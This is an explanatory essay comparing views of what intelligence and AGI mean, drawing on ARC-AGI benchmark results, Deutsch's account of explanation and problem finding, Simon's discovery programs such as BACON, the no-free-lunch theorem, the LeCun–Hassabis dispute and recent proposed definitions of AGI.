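By ARC Prize's figures, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's entry won with 91.25% on the private tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics chips for twelve hours. That is 12 minutes of one chip's time for each of the competition's 240 tasks. If such a chip rents for a dollar an hour, each task costs about $0.20, as in 2025.

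Far cheaper methods can solve some of the puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that searches for short rules and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks at $0.000035 each.

The games cost much more. ARC Prize gives the price of a whole run. For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, this was $26,098 for a standard score of 62.7% and $18,817 for 99.9% with the adapter. Human testers received about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The adapter run cost enough to pay for more than 1,000 human attempts, even if all of them had succeeded.

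But in an adapter run at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Chollet's formula covers information but not money or electricity, although the 2019 paper allows for versions that include them. Actions in a game are a rough stand-in for experience, so Astra did better than people on that part of the formula.

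These results also bear on Xu's claim that a machine-learning system shows no intelligence after training. In Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system, the network's weights stay fixed while it learns a game. The system tries short series of actions to test guesses about the rules, and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it consults later. If learning is what matters, it is hard to see why learning stored in a file should count for less than learning stored in a network's weights.

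### High scores and shortcuts

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse was responding to a slight change in the questioner's posture when the taps reached the right number, and it usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Mitchell regards AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

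A system could take a shortcut in ARC by using a surface pattern that happens to produce the right grid, or by drawing on long familiarity with the kinds of rules puzzle designers like. Chollet warned in 2019 that the tasks might overlap enough to allow such shortcuts. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that AI companies now tune their systems to the test's logic. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's competition, describes the reasoning of leading models as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage".

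Keeping test tasks private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it can still practise on thousands of similar puzzles. In Chollet's formula, such practice adds to prior knowledge and lowers generalization difficulty, so the same score represents less intelligence. The 2019 paper advises against using this kind of test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, which, applied strictly, would exclude every language model.

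Shortcuts explain the results on the games less convincingly. Astra wrote down rules and plans in its own shorthand. When ARC Prize let it run code, it built a model of the moving guards in one maze game and checked its predictions against what happened. Clever Hans had nothing comparable to these notes or this model. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra as an AGI, but the replays are good evidence that a leading model can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience of the game in front of it. It is unclear how much earlier practice on other games helped.

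### Learning as a kind of problem solving

Someone who defines intelligence as problem solving can accept most of this. Working out an unfamiliar game in a few moves is itself a problem, and a system that does it well is good at solving that kind of problem. Chollet comes close to agreeing when he argues in the 2019 paper that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is "actually a meta-task" of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. Wang calls intelligence "a methodology of problem-solving". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, takes the middle position that the everyday notion of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, but that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

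Calling learning a problem does not settle whether a measure of intelligence should count the resources used in learning. A system might need a vast amount of training, then be able to solve almost any problem people bring to it, but never learn anything more. Legg and Hutter would rate it highly, since they do not lower an agent's rating for the resources it uses. Chollet would rate it low, because most of its success comes from its earlier training.

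For most purposes, though, the efficient-learning view refines the idea that intelligence is the ability to solve problems. On this view, the best evidence of intelligence is solving problems for which the system had little relevant preparation. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the one true definition.

In science, the view of intelligence as problem solving and the view of it as efficient learning often favour the same systems. Nobody can supply 10,000 solved examples of an open problem, so a system has to solve it by learning from related problems. A mathematician who wants a proof may not care how much training the system needed, but this matters to someone who wants to know whether the same system could help in a field with few papers and little data.

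## Intelligence as finding problems and creating explanations

In Chollet's puzzles and Legg and Hutter's environments, someone else sets the goal. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games have to find out what counts as winning, but the designers decided that in advance. Some thinkers believe that tests like these leave out the more important part of intelligence, which is noticing that something needs explaining and inventing the explanation. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, since the solution may take only mathematical or experimental skill.

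The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has developed this view in detail. He does not doubt that a machine could think. In Sana's September 2025 podcast interview, *David Deutsch*, he argues that brains and computers are equally capable as hardware, and that AGI needs a kind of program nobody yet understands, even in principle.

### How an investigation starts

In *The Reach of Explanations*, Deutsch (2011) defines a problem as a conflict between ideas. Suppose an audience watches a conjurer saw an assistant in half, and the assistant then walks on stage unharmed. This puzzles only people who already believe that saws cut and that bodies don't rejoin, so a young child may be bored by it. Someone who has seen many such shows can always predict correctly that the assistant will be fine, without knowing how the trick works. To solve the problem, they need an explanation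 of what really happened.

Deutsch thinks science works in the same way. People once expected unsupported things to fall and lights to run out of fuel, yet the stars seemed to do neither. Both expectations turned out to be correct, because stars are in free fall and do use up their fuel, but discovering how took a lot of guessing and criticism. Nobody could have derived the idea of a distant ball of hot gas just by looking at dots in the sky, so somebody had to guess it. Observations then help scientists choose between guesses. Deutsch takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper, and adds that scientists need a theory to know what to look for before they can collect the crucial data.

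### Explanations that are hard to vary

Most guesses are wrong, and Deutsch thinks testing is not enough to weed them out. In a Greek myth about the seasons, Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, and a magic seed compels her to return to him every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter is sad and makes the world cold. The myth is testable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and it fails the test because Australia is warm when Greece is cold. But a believer could easily repair it by supposing that Demeter drives warmth away from wherever she is and into the southern hemisphere. The seed is just as easy to replace. In Deutsch's own variant, Persephone escapes and takes revenge each spring by filling the underworld with cool air, which pushes hot air up into the human world. Each version fits what the Greeks saw, so they had no reason to prefer one over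 another.

The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts by about 23.4° relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. At 50° north, roughly the latitude of Prague, the noon Sun stands 63.4° above the horizon at midsummer and 16.6° at midwinter. Ignoring the atmosphere, a square metre of level ground there receives about three times as much sunlight at noon in June as in December (sin 63.4° ÷ sin 16.6° ≈ 3.1). The same tilt determines where the Sun shines at midnight in summer, which is anywhere beyond 66.6° north or south. Changing the angle to improve one prediction would therefore spoil the others. If both hemispheres had turned out to have summer at the same time, no small change could have saved the theory. Deutsch calls an explanation like this "hard to vary", and thinks the search for such explanations sets science apart from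 myth.

One objection is that "hard to vary" is only Occam's razor under another name. In *David Deutsch: A new way to explain explanation*, a forum thread about a talk on the idea, one commenter takes the phrase to mean free of unnecessary details. Another replies that "everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary details either, but is still a bad explanation because it is easy to vary. "Everyone is really an altruist" would explain about as much. Deutsch's example of a simple but bad explanation is "Demeter did it". Legg and Hutter could answer that this is short only in English, and that a program simulating a goddess whose moods control the weather would be very long. So simplicity and being hard to vary may agree more often as standards than Deutsch suggests. A practical disadvantage of his standard is that he gives no way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary,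 so people have to judge each case.

The standard separates two kinds of success in AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, but Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that it does not explain the underlying physics or the steps by which a protein folds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make a similar complaint about AI's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They argue that it does not give people the insight and understanding that a proof should. Their complaint is not about whether the theorem is true, and mathematicians may still find an explanation in the proof after studying it longer.

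### Choosing one's own goals

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that a general intelligence also chooses what to aim for. Chess programs have improved since Alan Turing designed the first one in 1948 because programmers have increasingly narrowed the search to moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, invent a new game, or refuse to play. Deutsch accepts that thinking is, in the broadest sense, a search through possible ideas, but he thinks the search has no fixed objective, because goals are also ideas, which the thinker creates and revises along the way. In the Sana interview, he gives the example of a gardener who decides what the garden should be while working on it. He calls adding 357 to 753, which has a definite goal, "mindless".

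Deutsch concludes that nobody will create an AGI by setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. He thinks language models have perhaps doubled his writing speed, and he says they are going in "a great direction", but one "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI.

However, people do not fully choose their own motives, since evolution made them curious, and parents and teachers influenced what they became curious about. A doctoral student who solves a hard problem chosen by a supervisor has surely shown intelligence, and Wiles worked on a conjecture that was more than three centuries old. Deutsch could fairly reply that Wiles chose to spend years on the conjecture and had to think of many smaller problems along the way. But if that counts as finding problems, then finding problems differs from solving them only in degree,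 since even the General Problem Solver set its own subgoals.

Obedience is also weak evidence that a system cannot choose its own goals. Deutsch notes that an AGI could refuse to display its abilities. By the same reasoning, a model that always does what its users ask might be unable to choose goals, or might have the ability and not use it because of its training.

### What Deutsch accepted from Altman

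On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a hypothetical future model. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports the question. Suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could explain how it did so, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one. Its answer would still look like ordinary language-model output, but the solution would be real. Altman asked whether that would make it an AGI. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes."

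Windows Central's full headline makes solving quantum gravity the only condition, but the case Deutsch accepted also included the story. A model that solved quantum gravity because a physicist asked it to would not fit Altman's description, because it would not have chosen the problem for its own reasons. Deutsch also did not say that a system must pass this test to count as generally intelligent, and he could hardly have said so, because no human has solved quantum gravity. The phrase "definitive test" is Windows Central's. SlashGear connects the exchange with machine consciousness, but the question was about general intelligence.

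Deutsch thinks the story is how we recognise general intelligence in people. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". But a language model has learned from many stories by scientists about their own work, and could write a persuasive one that was false. A careful judge would want records of what the model had worked on before, which other problems it had considered and why it had dropped them.

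Earlier that month, the Sana interviewers had asked Deutsch what would be a sign of AGI. He answered that the sign would be in a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not in a machine. This seems to conflict with his reply to Altman, but the two are compatible if the Sana answer is about progress towards building an AGI and the reply to Altman is about recognising one that already exists. Deutsch makes the same distinction in his 2019 essay, where he says that people will know an AGI when they see one, but that this will not help them to create it.

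No model has yet done what Altman described. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped to produce "a candidate framework for quantizing gravity" in November 2026, but that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A candidate framework is not yet a solution, and a model that works to someone else's agenda cannot explain why it chose the problem, because it didn't choose it.

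Deutsch does not seem to have commented publicly on AI's recent proofs in mathematics. The discussion programme Technology, Computation and Superintelligence lists him as the speaker at a session on "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence" on 30 July 2026, so he probably still thought then that language models had important limits. Many of the most striking proofs came later. By the standard of his chess example, though, proving somebody else's conjecture is a search with a fixed goal, however difficult.

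### Art students and the still life

Deutsch's argument is philosophical, but the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi had already studied problem finding experimentally. In a study described in *The Creative Vision* (1976), they asked 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago to draw a still life. The room had two tables, one empty and the other holding 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a velvet hat and a glass prism. Each student chose some of the objects, arranged them on the empty table and drew them, without being told what sort of picture to aim for.

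Some students picked up a few things and soon began to draw. Others handled many objects, turned them over and kept changing the arrangement. The researchers measured problem finding by how many objects each student handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. Art experts then rated the drawings. Students who had explored more tended to get higher ratings for originality and, to a lesser extent, for overall quality, but not reliably for craftsmanship. About seven years later, they also tended to have had more success as artists.

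This is good evidence that finding a problem and carrying out the solution are partly separate skills, at least in drawing. It is less clear that one causes the other. With only 31 people, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the students who explored most may simply have cared most about art. Their choice was also fairly narrow, since the researchers had picked the objects and asked for a still life.

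### Choosing a problem as a kind of search

A student who tries one arrangement after another seems to be searching, and Herbert Simon thought that all problem finding was like this. In a 1973 paper on "ill-structured" problems, he discussed an architect who starts to design a house with only a vague idea of what it should be. As the design develops, the architect remembers further requirements, which turn the vague task into a series of smaller, more definite ones. The architect is in much the same position as Deutsch's gardener, but Simon thought heuristic search was the only process needed. In their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, Pat Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow argued that scientists find laws, design experiments and choose problems using the same kinds of heuristics that people use to solve puzzles.

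Simon and Deepak Kulkarni's 1988 program KEKADA is an example of problem choice. It modelled how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the way the liver makes urea. KEKADA formed an expectation before each simulated experiment. If the result was very different, it made the surprise its next topic and proposed experiments to investigate it. One surprise was that a little of the amino acid ornithine greatly increased urea production in liver tissue. Such a conflict between an observation and an expectation is close to Deutsch's definition of a problem, and a short rule was enough to detect it.

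Deutsch could object that the programmers chose the rule, and that KEKADA could never have decided that urea was boring. But scientists probably didn't choose their own tendency to attend to surprises either. If Simon is right, the problem-solving definition can cover problem finding as it covers learning, by counting "what should I work on next?" as a problem. The definition would then have to give substantial weight to that question, which ordinary tests don't include.

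Recognising a surprise is much easier than thinking of a question that will occupy other people for a century. Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, thinks AI may soon settle practically every problem that mathematicians now find interesting. Mathematicians would then have to discover new problems, which Davies calls "the most difficult thing in mathematics". Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who denies that AI is creative because no AI has come up with a question comparable to the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts.

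The charge is not entirely fair, since Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi stressed problem finding half a century ago. The researcher's standard is also so high that almost every human mathematician fails it too, and it takes time to apply. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, but its importance became clear only as later mathematicians found how much depended on it.

### How BACON found Kepler's third law

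The best-known program in *Scientific Discovery* is BACON, which Langley began in the 1970s. It looked for laws in tables of numbers, and its simplest version relied mainly on three rules:

1. If a quantity has nearly the same value in every case, report it as a law.
2. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
3. If one quantity rises as another falls, multiply them.

Kepler's third law, which he published in 1619, relates a planet's average distance from the Sun (D) to its period (P), the time it takes to complete an orbit. In this table, D is in multiples of the Earth's distance and P is in years.

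| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the second rule divides them to give D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the third rule multiplies the two and gives D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the third rule multiplies them and gives D³/P². The last column is constant apart from rounding, so the first rule records it as a law.

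None of the rules mentions planets. They also lead to Boyle's law in a single step, because the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature rises as its volume falls, and the product of the two is constant. Kepler had searched on and off for more than twenty years for a connection between the planets' distances and periods.

Yulin Qin and Simon later gave similar planetary data to 14 people without telling them what the numbers measured. Four of them found Kepler's law, using heuristics similar to BACON's. Simon took this as a sign that the discovery had not required any special creative process.

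### Collins's objection

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins objects that BACON found a pattern "in data that already fitted Kepler's Laws". It did not collect the data or separate them from noise. Collins argues that much of science is deciding what to look for and what counts as a result, and that Kepler was doing this when he established his laws.

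The table supports him. Both of its columns of data are relevant to the law, because someone had already left out the planets' brightness, colour and size. Kepler had to calculate the distances from the planets' recorded positions in the sky, and he did so by assuming that the planets, like the Earth, travel around the Sun. An astronomer who put the Earth at the centre would have had little reason to include a column for distance from the Sun. The volunteers in Qin and Simon's experiment had the same help as BACON, and they also knew there was a law to look for.

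Noise makes the objection stronger. When Langley and colleagues ran BACON on early measurements of Jupiter's four large moons, D³/P² varied from about 51 to 58. The program accepted this ratio as constant only because its users had allowed deviations of several per cent. It would have missed the law under a stricter limit and might have reported false laws under a much looser one.

But the objection has less force against the general idea that discovery is search. Kepler did not collect most of his data either. Brahe did, so a discoverer can rely on other people's observations. A program could also do some of the selecting. With ten columns instead of two, it would compare 45 pairs instead of one, which is more work of the same kind. But it could not select a quantity that nobody had thought of measuring, and Collins's point seems strongest there.

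Collins accepts that computers can make new discoveries in a "closed space", where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, including some that humans lack the endurance or calculating power to make. His examples include mathematical problems and protein folding. So the objection gives no reason to expect AI to fail in mathematics, or in sciences whose basic entities are no longer in dispute.

Deutsch's standard reveals another gap, which clean data would not fill. BACON's formula describes the orbits but does not explain them. Isaac Newton's theory does. For a circular orbit, the pull of the Sun's gravity has to supply the acceleration that keeps the planet on its path, so

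GM/D² = 4π²D/P², and therefore D³/P² = GM/4π²,

where M is the Sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the planet, which is why all six planets give the same value. For Jupiter's moons, M is Jupiter's mass, about a thousandth of the Sun's, so their value is about a thousandth as large in the same units. The theory is also hard to vary. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, D⁴/P² would be constant and the table would refute the theory.

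Later versions of BACON could introduce a hidden property, such as the specific heat of a substance, to account for regular differences between cases. Such a program might have assigned one number to the Sun and another to Jupiter. It would have needed a theory of gravity to recognise those numbers as masses and connect them with the fall of an apple.

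## What "general" means in artificial general intelligence

BACON's rules apply to gases as well as to planets, so the program is slightly general. But its simplest version could find only laws that can be written by multiplying and dividing the quantities in its table, and it could not play chess or write a letter. Every problem solver so far has had limits, and a theorem about learning seems to show that limits are unavoidable.

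### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved the best-known version of the no-free-lunch theorem in the 1990s. He showed that all methods of predicting unseen cases do equally well on average if every possible learning problem counts equally.

The smallest case has two inputs, A and B, each labeled yes or no. A learner sees A's label and has to guess B's. There are four ways to label the inputs, and four fixed rules for guessing.

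| A | B | Always guess yes | Always guess no | Copy A's label | Guess the opposite of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes | no | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| no | yes | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| no | no | wrong | right | right | wrong |

Every rule is right in two of the four rows, which is no better than tossing a coin. Seeing A's label rules out two of the rows, but B has a different label in each of the two that remain.

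More data does not help. With n inputs, k possible labels and m labels already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings still fit the data, and the same number of them give an unseen input each of the k labels. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. About 288 quintillion of these functions turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. As many of them turn 0 into 9 as into 0, though most people who saw those three results would guess that 0 turns into 0.

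Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to a series of problems, so a learner cannot find out from experience which functions to expect, and success on earlier problems gives no reason to expect success on the next. They imagine a population of creatures, each of which is born with a fixed function and dies if it answers the day's question wrongly. If the first generation has every possible function in equal numbers, those that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

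### Why regularities matter

The theorem treats all problems as equally likely, including those with no pattern. Suppose instead that A and B usually have the same label, so that yes-yes and no-no each occur 45% of the time, and yes-no and no-yes 5% each. Copying A's label is then right 90% of the time, and guessing the opposite is right only 10% of the time. A learner can therefore beat chance if it expects the regularities that exist in its world.

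Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that real datasets have plenty of regularities and so compress well, whereas a long list of random labels can hardly ever be compressed. To test whether different fields share the same sort of structure, they turned tables of data, on airline delays for instance, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. Even language models with random, untrained weights were biased towards simple sequences. This is fairly good evidence that one kind of learner can suit many fields.

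In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert cautions that knowing that the world is uneven does not tell anyone which method to use. In a world that usually gave A and B opposite labels, copying A's label to B would be the worst rule. A learner can therefore be general only for some range of worlds. Our world seems to suit learners that prefer simple patterns, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the patterns. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by asking how briefly a learner could describe a pattern using the information it already has.

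*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, uses the theorem to dismiss any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. It also restates the theorem as a point about resources, that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that effort on one task doesn't help with another, but someone who learns arithmetic to keep accounts can also use it in astronomy. The theorem rules out a system that is good at every possible problem, but not one that is good at most of the problems in our world.

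### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had put the case more bluntly in December 2025, on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said, because the phrase means human-level intelligence and human intelligence is specialized. In an explanation quoted by Fast Company (2025), he says people feel that their intelligence is general because they judge it by the problems they can imagine, and there are many they cannot. His favourite example is chess, where people lack the memory to search through enough lines of play. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he adds that a $30 gadget can beat them.

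Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, covers every computable environment. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation given the right program. Hassabis said a system with this kind of architecture could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

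The chess example is weak because people can lose to a machine at chess and still have general ability, just as a decathlete can lose to specialists in most single events and still be a good all-round athlete.

LeCun's point about unimaginable problems is stronger. A grid of 8 × 8 squares, each black or white, can form 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 quintillion. A rule that sorts these patterns into "yes" and "no" without any regularity takes one bit per pattern to store, or about 2.3 million terabytes. A human brain has at most about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) connections, so it could hardly hold one such rule, and nearly all possible rules are of this kind. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems. However, the rest are almost entirely the patternless problems that the no-free-lunch theorem depends on, and few people would ever want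 to solve one. LeCun's argument would be more troubling if he could show that people are blind to many regular, useful problems.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines applies equally to a home computer from 1985, which could also run any program with unlimited time and memory but which nobody considers generally intelligent. The hard part is finding the right program. Suppose it is 100 bits long, about as much information as 12 typed characters. A learner that tried every program of that length, at a billion per second, could need 40 trillion years, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A learner with good assumptions about the task might need only a few hours. For a patternless rule, more time would not help, because the labels of all but one of the grid patterns give no information about the last label.

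In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that a universal machine can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly. If intelligence includes responding quickly enough, he argues, the imitation may be much less intelligent than the original.

Hassabis has a point about the difference between breadth and strength. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay in Noema, compares early language models with ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but general-purpose. The comparison is limited because people had to write ENIAC's programs, while a generally intelligent system would have to work out for itself what to do.

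The two men disagree less than their language suggests. LeCun tells Manyika there is "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain, including science. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and thought it might take another breakthrough or two. Both accept that finite systems specialize. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the set of tasks, how often each one comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. LeCun means every computable task under realistic limits, while Hassabis means every computable task without those limits, so each can be right about his own question.

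Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to surpass people at anything important people do, and can also do useful things people cannot. They would judge it by how fast it learns new tasks, much as Chollet would. They reject several rival definitions because those cover only a chosen subset of tasks. Their own definition has the same problem, because somebody has to decide which tasks are important, although it does avoid the word "general".

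### Gopnik's trade-offs

The psychologist Alison Gopnik also denies that there is any general intelligence, "artificial or natural", but for a different reason. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Gopnik says that different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their minds change so fast that they are bad at long-term planning. Gopnik expects similar trade-offs in machines and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

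A system that faces a trade-off between two abilities can't be the best at both at once, but it can still be fairly good at both, as most adults are at learning and planning. If trade-offs were the main pattern, people who did well on one mental test would tend to do badly on others. Spearman found that they tended to do well on the others too.

Language models show the same pattern of positive correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that in psychology "general" refers to correlations between abilities, regardless of how many abilities there are. Across 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies. The figure was high partly because newer models were better at everything, but the factor still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the trend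 over time.

Krakauer also sees signs of growing specialization. On four of the tests, the share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, but the later group had only four models, far too few to be sure. After Krakauer removed the general factor, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce about the same result. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, what is left over has to nearly cancel out, which makes the average correlation about −0.25. The negative correlations are therefore little evidence of trade-offs.

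A strong general factor also doesn't show that a system is broad. All five tests were written, so a model could have come top in every one even if it couldn't do physical tasks such as cooking.

### The well-educated adult as a yardstick

One way to specify the set of tasks is by what people can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require AGI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of studies of how scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10% of the total score, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI.

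| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

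Most of the tests are tasks that people find easy. To test long-term memory storage, a tester might ask the system to recall the grocery list from an earlier conversation. Long-term memory retrieval includes not making things up, for which both models scored zero out of four points. Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure minds, not sensors or limbs.

At least one row is out of date. GPT-5 earned only half of the points for induction, the ability to work out an unstated rule. The paper counts the ARC puzzles as induction, and leading models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 by November 2026.

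The zero for memory storage raises the question of how much one missing ability should lower the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent, yet under equal weights it would lose only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a system could score 90% and still be crippled by "amnesia", and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The choice of formula greatly affects the total, since multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would have given GPT-5 a zero.

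Developers can partly make up for a model's missing memory by giving it a very long input. The paper calls this a "capability contortion", which hides the weakness without fixing it. The term seems a little harsh, since people also use notebooks to make up for poor memories, but a notebook is a poor substitute when the task depends on weeks of experience.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

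In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment for Nature that it has. They start from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then ask what evidence would be enough if the system were a person. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence:

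- ordinary conversation and basic literacy, as in a Turing test;
- expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields;
- superhuman performance, such as revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think the leading models have already reached the first two, and that hardly any human reaches the third. Their conclusion is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." They set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence, so they do not answer LeCun and Gopnik.

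Chen and his colleagues also answer the objection that models have no bodies. They respond that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to them only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story objects on Daily Nous that this reply changes the standard. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by the range of human cognitive tasks, but when one of those tasks involves controlling a body, they call the requirement anthropocentric. The alien may be intelligent without having general intelligence in their sense. They could avoid the problem by excluding bodily skills from their definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

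Another objection is that models do not set their own goals. Chen and his colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. Most people would probably call such an oracle intelligent, but Deutsch would not, so the example mainly shows that the two sides use the word "intelligent" differently.

Children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. The four authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who reached it in one. This is true of chess skill but less convincing about intelligence, because many people would consider the faster learner more intelligent, and Chollet's whole definition rests on that judgement.

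Chen and his colleagues say that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines in the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that we also know that other people have brains like ours. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery, but not if we know that the shop may stock convincing fakes. Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a different source. But it can still be strong evidence if the problems a machine solves are varied and new enough to rule out a lookup table.

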